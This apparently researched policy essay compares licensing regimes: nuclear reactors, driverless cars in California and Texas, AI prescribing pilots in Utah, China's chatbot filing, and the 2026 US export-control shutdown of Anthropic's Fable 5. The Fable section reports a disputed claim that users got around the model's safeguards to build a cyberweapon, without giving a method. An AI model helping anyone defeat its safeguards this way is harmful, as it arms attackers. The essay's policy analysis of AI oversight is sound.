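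Productivity fell too. Between 1976 and 1987, the steel that nuclear workers installed per hour dropped by 40%, and the concrete by 50%. The sharpest fall came right after Three Mile Island, which again suggests that regulation played a part. But Eash-Gates and colleagues also cite interviews indicating that skilled workers lost 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly to poor management, such as crews getting in each other's way.

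Cheap gas helps explain why a revival of nuclear power failed, though it came too late to explain the stall of the 1970s. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licences for 14 large reactors. Companies started building four. They finished two at Vogtle in Georgia, for about $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion, and abandoned two in South Carolina after spending $9 billion. Construction never began on the other ten. Most of their owners had waited seven to ten years for a licence, partly because some changed their plans, and in the meantime fracking had made gas cheap. Faster licensing might have got a few more reactors started, but Vogtle's costs suggest that their owners could have regretted building them.

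### France and South Korea

France and South Korea license reactors too, so the mere existence of a licence can't explain American costs.

| | United States | France | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered reactors | Dozens of utilities | One national utility | One national utility |
| Designs | Many, often changed during construction | Long series of similar plants | A standard design from the 1990s |
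| Months to build | 40–60 in the 1960s, later 150–200 | 65–90 for the main early series | 64, falling to 55, for the standard design |
| Overnight cost | Rose steeply | Rose modestly within a series, more with each new design | Fell, according to the utility |

The American and French building times come from Pielke, and the South Korean ones from NS Energy, a trade publication. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA, 2020) likewise concludes from these programmes that countries can build reactors at lower cost and risk under the right framework.

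When a single buyer repeats one design, the regulator has less to review and the builders get more practice. American utilities ordered plants one at a time from competing suppliers, so even plants with the same reactor model differed in other ways. This was more the industry's choice than the NRC's.

Lower costs in France and South Korea may also have come from weaker oversight. The French safety authority did not become independent of the government until 2006. In 2012 and 2013, South Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts. France has since lost its advantage. After a long gap in construction, its Flamanville 3 reactor took 17 years and cost about four times the original estimate, which suggests that a country loses the skill of building reactors when it stops.

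### Deaths from too much caution

Preventing a reactor from opening eliminates its risk of a meltdown, but people still need electricity, and air pollution from coal plants kills people every year. The harm from excessive caution is unusually easy to see in nuclear power because researchers can observe which plants run instead.

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied Germany, which closed more than half of its nuclear capacity in the years after the 2011 Fukushima accident. They used hourly data and machine learning to predict how much each power plant would have run without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. At that rate, the pollution would take less than four years to kill 4,000 people, the number of eventual deaths that a United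 Nations-backed study projected among the people most exposed to radiation from Chernobyl.

The estimate depends on other research into how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes, but unless it is far too high, the closures did more harm than good. It measures the effect of a political decision to close working plants, not of slow licensing of new ones. Edson Severnini (2017) studied a case closer to regulatory caution, the shutdown of two American nuclear plants over safety concerns in 1985. Coal replaced almost all of their output, and babies born in the areas with more pollution weighed less.

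The loss from reactors that nobody built is much harder to estimate. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) compares history with a scenario in which the rapid progress of the 1960s continued, and finds that the forgone benefits are substantial. But manufacturers sold several reactors of that period at a loss to attract customers, so prices initially fell more than costs did.

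### Faster licences since 2024

The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 made licensing cheaper without changing the safety standard. The NRC charged applicants $300 an hour, and the average combined licence took nearly 90,000 hours of review, according to the Harvard Law Review's *ADVANCE Act Strikes Right Balance for Nuclear Energy Regulation* (2024). The Act cut the rate to about $160 for advanced reactors, which would reduce the average bill from $27 million to about $14 million. The saving helps start-ups, but even the full fee is less than 0.1% of what Vogtle cost. The Act also refunds the fees of the first successful applicants in certain categories, and lets the NRC hire up to 210 specialists outside the normal civil service rules. Applicants still need an environmental review and a public hearing.

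One of Trump's four executive orders on nuclear power in May 2025 went much further. It told the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, cut staff, and strictly limit when it may demand design changes during construction. Those limits address one of the best-supported causes of the old cost increases. The order also told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation do harm in proportion to their size. The order calls that assumption unscientific, but the National Academies endorsed it in 2006.

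An order now requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power as well as its safety. This could correct a regulator's tendency to fear accidents more than delay. But Congress created the NRC in 1974 because its predecessor both promoted and regulated the industry, and the order moves partway back towards that arrangement.

The new rules have come more slowly than the order demanded. The order set a deadline of February 2026 for proposals, but Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reported a 553-page proposal in July. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse evidence from reactors already authorised by the energy or defence departments. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported that the NRC announced in November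 that its independent advisory committee would concentrate on new designs and other significant safety issues.

Reviews are already much faster. In September 2026 the NRC approved construction of a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026). In November it approved construction of four small reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, meeting its 18-month schedule. This was the third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year, according to the NRC (2026). These reviews are not directly comparable with the earlier waits of seven to ten years, because those were for combined licences, which also cover operation, and the new plants still need operating licences.

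Neither owner has committed to building. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which owns the Clinch River project, has not announced a construction date and is still negotiating who will share the cost. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). If slow licensing was the main obstacle, both projects should go ahead fairly soon. If they stall despite having permits, as ten large reactors did in the 2010s, construction costs will be the more likely explanation.

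## Self-driving cars and medical AI: systems that already need a licence

Some DMVs already license AI. In May 2012 Nevada's DMV issued the first American licence to test a self-driving car on public roads, for a Toyota Prius that Google had modified. Before issuing it, officials rode along on a test drive in Las Vegas. The journalist Mark Harris later reported in IEEE Spectrum that Google had chosen the route and that its engineers had to take control of the car twice.

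California has since built a much stricter system. A company there has to persuade a state agency that its AI drives safely before the public can ride in the car, which is close to what the MONITOR bill would require for advanced models.

### The California permits

In California, a company first needs a permit to test self-driving cars with a trained driver behind the wheel, then a second to test them without a driver, and a third to deploy them commercially. These stages resemble graduated licensing for teenagers. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must complete at least 50,000 miles of testing in each of the first two phases, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

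An average American takes nearly four years to drive 50,000 miles, so the requirement should expose a really bad driver. It can't show much about deaths, because one person dies on American roads for roughly every 80 million miles driven. The DMV therefore also requires a safety case, a document that explains how the car works and gives evidence on at least 14 areas of safety. It can hire outside experts to help judge the document. Before allowing deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk". Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) points out that the rules don't define this term. The federal government encourages companies to publish safety assessments but doesn't require or approve them. The cars must still meet the ordinary federal vehicle standards.

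State law requires the company to show that it can pay $5 million for injuries, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. The company must also report collisions, system failures, cars that get stuck and miles driven. It needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days on which the cars operate, and it may have to drive more test miles and revise its safety case to get one. An AI agency would need a similar list of changes to decide when a modified model requires new approval.

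Other parts of the 2026 rules deal with problems that appeared once the cars were in use. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send a company a notice of a violation, and it must respond within 72 hours. Emergency officials can tell a company to clear an area, and it must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed, area or weather conditions, so it doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and suspending the permit.

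A company needs a separate permit to carry passengers from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxis and similar services. It must get the matching DMV permit first. A company can offer only free rides under a CPUC pilot permit and needs a deployment permit to charge fares. The CPUC also reviews how the company will protect passengers, and it publishes ride data every quarter.

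The DMV originally planned stricter rules. Its first draft of the deployment rules, in December 2015, would have required a licensed driver in every car, ready to take over. *The First Automated Cars Will Probably Need Licensed Drivers At the Wheel* (Groden, 2016) reported Google's objection that this excluded people who cannot drive. R Street's *California DMV stops short of fully embracing driverless cars* criticised a requirement for certification by outside testing bodies, because no such bodies existed. The DMV dropped both requirements, and from April 2018 companies could apply for driverless permits. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills could run into the same problem as the certification requirement if they take effect before enough competent organisations exist to verify frontier models.

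### Uber goes to Arizona

In December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a testing permit, although the permit cost only $150 and about 20 companies already had one. It argued that its cars did not count as autonomous because a human had to monitor them. A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. Uber trucked them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed the company and criticised California's bureaucracy.

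In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, and the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The board blamed the driver's inattention and Uber's poor safety culture, and listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor.

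A California testing permit might not have saved Herzberg. Uber had obtained one in March 2017, and the car that killed her had a human behind the wheel, as California required at that stage. But California also required companies with permits to report how often a human took over, and those reports were public. Waymo reported about one takeover per 5,600 miles for 2017. The New York Times found from internal documents that Uber was struggling to reach one per 13 miles in Arizona, where it did not have to tell anyone. Companies count takeovers differently, but a gap that large should have worried any regulator who saw it.

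### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had all the permits it needed. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

On October 2 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

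Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the employees showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the DMV learned about the dragging only later, from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging because they wanted the video to show what happened.

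On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect, citing both the danger and the misrepresentation. Cruise could still test with a driver. Two days later the company stopped driverless operations in every state, including those that had not ordered it to. General Motors ended the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

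The licence let the state take unsafe cars off the road within a day of deciding to, as a licence should. But the DMV took three weeks to decide, partly because it depended on Cruise for the facts. The case also shows the limits of testing. Cruise had driven millions of driverless miles and published a study in which its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, but neither the driving nor the study revealed that the car would try to pull over with a person trapped underneath.

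### Waymo's growth and its crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, grew large under the same permits. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month in the state and 50% more than a year earlier. But growth has slowed. The third-quarter total of 4.08 million rides was 3% lower than in the second quarter, when the company had also stopped using freeways for a time.

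Hubbard's figures, from the CPUC, include 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles, or 6.0 per million. That is the lowest rate in seven quarters of data, but we can't compare it with the rate for human drivers, because the CPUC counts any contact and most people never report a scraped bumper.

Kusano and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the crashes Waymo reported to the federal government with police records of human crashes in the same places, and adjusted for injuries not reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. A company update covering 127 million miles to September 2025 put the reduction in serious crashes at about 90%. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026),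 the company's newer figures show that the advantage has not shrunk as the fleet has grown.

The second comparison used insurance claims. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo faced nine property damage claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would have faced about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims. Insurance claims avoid most of the problem of unreported crashes, but they mainly count crashes for which someone blames the insured driver. Both of Waymo's injury claims were still open when the study appeared.

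Waymo employees took part in both studies, and the insurer Swiss Re in the second. Waymo's cars are also newer and better maintained than most, and the company chooses where and when they drive. The human averages include drunk drivers and old cars, so Waymo's lead over a sober, experienced driver in a new car is probably smaller. But the differences are so large, in two different kinds of data, that Waymo's cars are very likely safer than ordinary drivers on the roads they use.

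The evidence on deaths is weaker. Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo now drives that far in about 16 months. The DMV could not have waited for such evidence, because the company could collect it only by deploying the cars.

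None of this shows how much the permits contributed. Waymo runs much the same driving software in Arizona, which doesn't have California's rules, and has a good record there too. It may be cautious wherever it operates. California's rules did more to reveal Cruise's problems than to make Waymo careful.

### Texas and the lighter states

Most states require much less than California. Florida requires no permit at all, and Arizona accepts a written statement that a driverless car can obey traffic laws and stop safely if it fails. Texas required no state permission from 2017 and barred cities from making their own rules, which left local officials with few options when something went wrong. In late 2025, Austin's school district recorded at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on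 and off. Waymo declined, updated its software instead, and issued a recall in December.

A Texas law passed in 2025 now requires companies to get authorisation from the state DMV before operating driverless vehicles commercially. Enforcement began on May 28, 2026. The Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* describes a system that is legally a licence but works mostly by self-certification:

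| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of safety | A safety case that the DMV evaluates | A signed statement on six points, such as obeying traffic law and carrying insurance |
| Required testing | 50,000 miles with a driver, then 50,000 without | None |
| A separate permit for carrying paying passengers | Yes | No |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Unreasonable risk, among others | Operation that endangers the public through likely serious injury or death |
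| Speed of withdrawal | Can be immediate | After a chance to fix the problem and to appeal |

The Texas authorisation is free and never expires. If the DMV wants to withdraw it, the company can ask for a hearing, and gets its authorisation back if the hearing isn't held within 60 days. This protects companies from arbitrary decisions by officials, but it would have been too slow for a case like Cruise's. The law is too new for anyone to compare crash rates before and after it.

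The clearest evidence that California's rules drove companies away comes from trucking. California banned driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds until April 2026, and the industry developed in Texas. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Kodiak is based in California but has done most of its driving in Texas. Texas also has long, busy freight routes and good weather, so some of this would have happened anyway. Tesla likewise chose Austin for its first robotaxi service in June 2025, and at first offered rides in the San Francisco area only with a human driver.

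Robotaxis as a whole did not leave California, where they need a demanding permit, although a ban had moved the trucks elsewhere. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relays Bloomberg estimates that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, out of roughly 3,600 nationwide. California has the strictest rules of any state, yet it had nearly 60% of the fleet. Austin, Dallas and Houston together had about 450 cars.

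The permits may still have delayed driverless services. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, but could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023. San Francisco is a harder place to drive, so we don't know how much of the nearly three-year gap the regulators caused. San Francisco and Los Angeles are also rich, crowded markets near Waymo's headquarters, so a company will accept a lot of paperwork to serve them.

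Investors do not seem to think the rules will ruin the business. Waymo's backers have valued it at $126 billion (Hong, 2026). But the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $372 million. Waymo has shown that a licensed AI service can grow quickly and attract capital, but not yet that it can make a profit.

### An AI that prescribes acne cream

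Utah has begun something similar in medicine. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health started a one-year pilot in which an AI system examines photographs and medical details from adults with acne and prescribes a cream or gel. The system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it cannot treat severe acne or prescribe pills.

According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, up to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews the issued prescriptions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* instead describes two doctors approving every prescription at first, weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly samples in the third.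 The system can advance only if doctors agree with at least 95% of its decisions and it has never missed a case it should have refused.

If the system makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 200, there is only a 39% chance that the mistake will appear in the first 100 patients, and a 92% chance that it will appear in the first 500. Much rarer mistakes would probably not appear at all. That many patients is enough for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but would be far too few for heart drugs. Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect test, because it doesn't show whether the patients' skin improved.

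Utah calls the arrangement "regulatory mitigation" and stresses that it does not license the company to practise medicine. A human doctor's name is on every prescription, patients can still sue, and the company must have insurance or be able to cover claims itself. In practice, though, the agreement is a temporary licence, because the company needs the state's permission to operate this way and the state can end the agreement at any time.

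Utah's earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, began with less consultation. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and urged the state to suspend it immediately. The state kept it going, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied to the board, describing each agreement as "a controlled test". The board now has a working group that discusses new proposals with the office.

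The state has also tightened Doctronic's terms. Originally the system could move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it must complete 250 in each group of medicines, and the state has removed two drugs from the list, one of them a treatment for irregular heartbeat. Counting each group separately makes sense because, even within the single task of renewing prescriptions, how the system handles blood pressure pills is weak evidence of how it handles antidepressants.

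Federal law may be a bigger obstacle. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. If Nolla's system counts as a medical device, it may have needed the FDA's permission before the pilot started.

### The Cicero Institute's bill

The Cicero Institute, a conservative policy group, wants states to go much further. Its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would create a new kind of health care provider, a company licensed by the state to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI, in some cases without human supervision. Low-risk tools that only inform or advise would need no licence.

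New companies would get a provisional licence for two years, during which the state could limit the number of patients or require doctors to review cases. They would get a full licence after showing that their AI performed at least as well as human clinicians. The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application. If it missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence after swearing that it met the requirements. This automatic licence would last only 90 days or until the state decided, which makes the rule milder than the default approval in American drug law before 1962. However, a badly staffed office could still let an unexamined system treat patients.

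The bill would make new restrictions hard to adopt. A rule that materially limited what licensed AI could do would need strong evidence of a risk to patients and a two-thirds vote of a nine-member board. Four members could therefore block it, and four seats would go to experts in fields such as health technology and AI. The institute wants to stop doctors from using safety rules to keep out competitors. That is a reasonable worry, given what economists have found about licensing in skilled professions, but the bill would give the new industry a similar advantage.

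It would also let a provisional provider treat people with terminal or life-threatening illnesses regardless of any cap on patient numbers, if they consented and a doctor referred them. These patients may have the most to gain when no specialist is available. But mistakes with them are also the most dangerous, and the hardest to notice because many would have deteriorated anyway, so Utah had good reason to start with acne.

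Versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and health workers have objected strongly. In *Healthcare workers warn*, published by the AFT, a union that represents nurses as well as teachers, Michael Massey, a doctor in training, complains that nobody would be accountable for mistakes. This overstates the problem, because the company would need malpractice insurance and could lose its licence. Azra Bihorac's criticism in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) is more precise. The state would cap some damages during the provisional period. Patients could sue the company, but the doctor it names as medical director would not automatically be liable for the AI's decisions, and nobody who made the decision could lose their career over it.

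Bihorac contrasts the bill with the American Medical Association's position, which would license an AI system "to operate in a defined clinical capacity" but not to practise medicine. Doctors have an economic interest in that position too, but it is still safer than the bill, because it is far easier for a regulator to test whether a system treats acne well than whether it is a good doctor.

### Why one task is easier to license

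Regulators can compare an AI that drives or prescribes with humans who do the same job. No equivalent standard exists for a general-purpose model, and human performance is the wrong comparison for the worst risks. For example, the risk from a model's knowledge of viruses depends on how much it would help a terrorist, not on whether it exceeds a biologist's.

Regulators can also set limits on a system that does a single task. California can forbid a self-driving car to drive in fog, and Utah can exclude pregnant patients from a medical AI service. Regulators can relax these limits as evidence comes in. A general model has too many uses to limit in this way, though its developer can try to block certain requests.

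Mistakes by a single-task system also tend to be frequent and small enough to learn from. California's regulators received reports of 201 Waymo collisions in three months, most of them probably minor, so they could spot a problem early if that number rose. An agency worried about engineered pandemics would not have a similar series of small incidents to monitor.

One response is to license uses of AI instead of models, leaving cars to the DMV and medicine to the medical boards. Each agency would then work on a task it already understands. But no existing agency licenses the writing of computer viruses, so this approach would not cover the dangers that most worry the sponsors of the bills in Congress. General chatbots would also go unlicensed. Someone with acne can already ask one for advice without any of Utah's safeguards, and the Cicero Institute argues that strict rules for medical AI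 lead patients to use such unregulated tools instead.

That argument is stronger for advice than for treatment, because a pharmacist won't fill a prescription from a chatbot. The DMV has a similar advantage because a driverless car has to use public roads, where the police can stop it. A general model can work entirely on computers, so an agency that wanted to enforce a licence would have to control the developer or the data centre.

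## Licensing of AI models in China and the United States

General-purpose AI models have needed something like official permission in two countries. Since August 2023, China has made companies file public chatbots with a regulator before launch. The United States has no such law, but in June 2026 its government forced one company's best models off the market and delayed another's.

### How filing works in China

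China's interim rules on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for any service offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly every chatbot. They exempt research and internal use, so a company can train a model without approval. An earlier draft would have required developers to guarantee that their training data were accurate, but the final version requires them only to take steps to improve the data.

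A company first tests its own model against a technical standard from February 2024, which lists 31 risks and sets pass marks. Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They then ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

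The company sends the results, its list of banned keywords and other documents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model themselves by asking it questions, and then the national office reviews the case. If the model passes, the company gets a filing number, which it has to display. Someone who builds an app on a model that has already passed needs only a simpler local registration.

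China calls the procedure a filing, but it works as a deployment licence because a company can't launch a public chatbot until the regulator accepts it. The regulator counted 64 accepted services at the end of 2023, 302 a year later and 611 by November 1, 2025. That is about 20 new services a month in 2024 and 31 a month in the first ten months of 2025. Many of these are specialised services, so the total is a poor measure of the number of leading models.

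The regulator does not publish waiting times, and the rules set no deadline for its decision. Baidu showed its chatbot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone five and a half months later, on August 31, but the rules were not in force for most of that time. In July 2024 the Financial Times described a company that failed its first review and received no clear explanation. Its staff asked people at other companies what to change, and it passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months in total.

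### Why Chinese AI grew anyway

Chinese firms now make the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 the start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that the United States could regulate AI at home without stifling competition, as China and European states do.

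China's record shows that compulsory filing need not stop an AI industry. It is much weaker evidence about a safety licence, mainly because the Chinese tests are about content. An official who asks a chatbot about the 1989 Tiananmen protests can see at once whether the answer breaks the rules, but would find it far harder to tell whether a model could guide a skilled terrorist through making a virus. A company that fails the Chinese test can also fix the problem fairly easily, by adding keywords to a filter or training the model to refuse more often. A pass mark of 90% may be good enough for embarrassing answers, but nobody would accept it for weapons instructions.

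The filing system also has the least effect on the products in which Chinese firms lead, which are models that developers can download. It covers services offered to the public in mainland China and doesn't clearly apply to publishing a model for download. A licence meant to prevent catastrophes would have to cover such releases, because a firm can't take a model back once it has been released.

Chinese developers were also sheltered from foreign rivals. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so a company waiting for approval lost few customers to them. American limits on chip exports, however, slowed Chinese developers. Nobody has separated the effect of filing from these influences, so we don't know whether Chinese AI would have grown faster without the filing requirement.

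### From "just like an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

President Trump scrapped a Biden-era requirement that AI companies share their safety test results with the government. His administration became more interested in testing after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Mythos in April 2026. On May 4, Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that officials were considering a government review of new models.

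Two days later Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that future models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release. Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had just expanded its voluntary testing programme. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already had.

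Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed the signing that day, telling reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (Görgen (2026), *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). He signed a version on June 2. Earlier drafts included a request that developers provide 90 days of access before release, which the final order reduced to 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

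The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, cited this clause as evidence that the order would not become an FDA for AI, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

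### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos with strong safeguards, on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The company could not sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about every minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived.

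The government used export controls, which normally apply to goods such as advanced chips. The Commerce Department can send a company a letter that immediately requires a licence for a particular export, without consulting the public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It finds the legal basis plausible but uncertain, because it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In January the House had passed a bill to cover foreign remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

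The two sides also disagreed about the facts. According to Sacks, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards and build a working cyberweapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick that revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The company also said the government and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch. Outsiders can't tell who was right, because the government never published its evidence. Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account.

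It was also unclear what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. One official told reporters that the model had to stay locked until the government strengthened its own computer systems, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. No developer could meet that condition by improving its product. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, later said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

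The department withdrew the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them (DW). Fable returned on July 1. In July the head of the export control bureau told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

### OpenAI waits for GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. At the government's request, OpenAI started on June 26 with a preview for about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The general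 release was set for July 9, 13 days after the preview began (Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

When OpenAI announced the preview, it objected that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users. Once he had permission, Altman called the process "very productive", though he had good reason to be polite because he expected to go through it again with the next model.

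### The charge of licensing without rules

Critics with very different politics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system without any of the rules that usually come with one. Dean Ball, who had opposed an FDA for AI in the debate with Tegmark, retold the events as a parable. *Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026) imagines a country without a drug regulator, where officials offer voluntary reviews of new medicines. One company declines, a few of its patients are hospitalized, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, the country has gone from hardly any regulation to extreme caution. Ball complained that there was "no actual policy to criticize", only two hostile parties giving different accounts.

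Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a similar case in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*. Londoño dislikes FDA-style approval, but argues that a regulator created by Congress at least has to decide on technical grounds, explain its decisions and hear appeals. Anthropic had to negotiate in private instead. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the left-leaning Center for American Progress worries more about favouritism. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and a president who decides in secret could hold back one company's model while letting a rival's through.

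The administration denies that it licenses AI. "There will not be an FDA for AI," said Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House adviser on AI, on July 3 (PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026)). He said making developers hire a team of lawyers before each release would put "sand in the gears". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Sacks described the order against Fable as a last resort against one uncooperative company.

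The denial is hard to accept for Fable. In his letter ending the controls, Lutnick wrote that "a license is no longer required" to export the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), which implies that a license had been required for the previous 18 days. The denial is more defensible for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI could legally have released it on June 26. But two weeks earlier the government had shown what it could do to a company that refused a request, and OpenAI could hardly have ignored that.

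The critics are therefore right that the government acquired much of a licensing agency's power, though that doesn't make its decisions wrong. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If Fable could have helped criminals build cyberweapons, switching it off for a few weeks was reasonable, and the government had no better law to use.

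### A watchdog, an accord and auditors

The companies complained about the improvised process, and by July the Treasury had drawn up an alternative. It modelled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers with their money and under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI version would test the safety of leading models with the industry's help. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan that week, in which technical experts would review models and the companies would pay for the staff and computing power. Claims Journal reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who seldom agree, both praised it.

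The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which does the testing now, has an annual budget of $15 million but needs $84 million, by one estimate. A body funded by the industry could have a larger budget, but it would depend on a handful of large companies, a weakness it would share with Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets.

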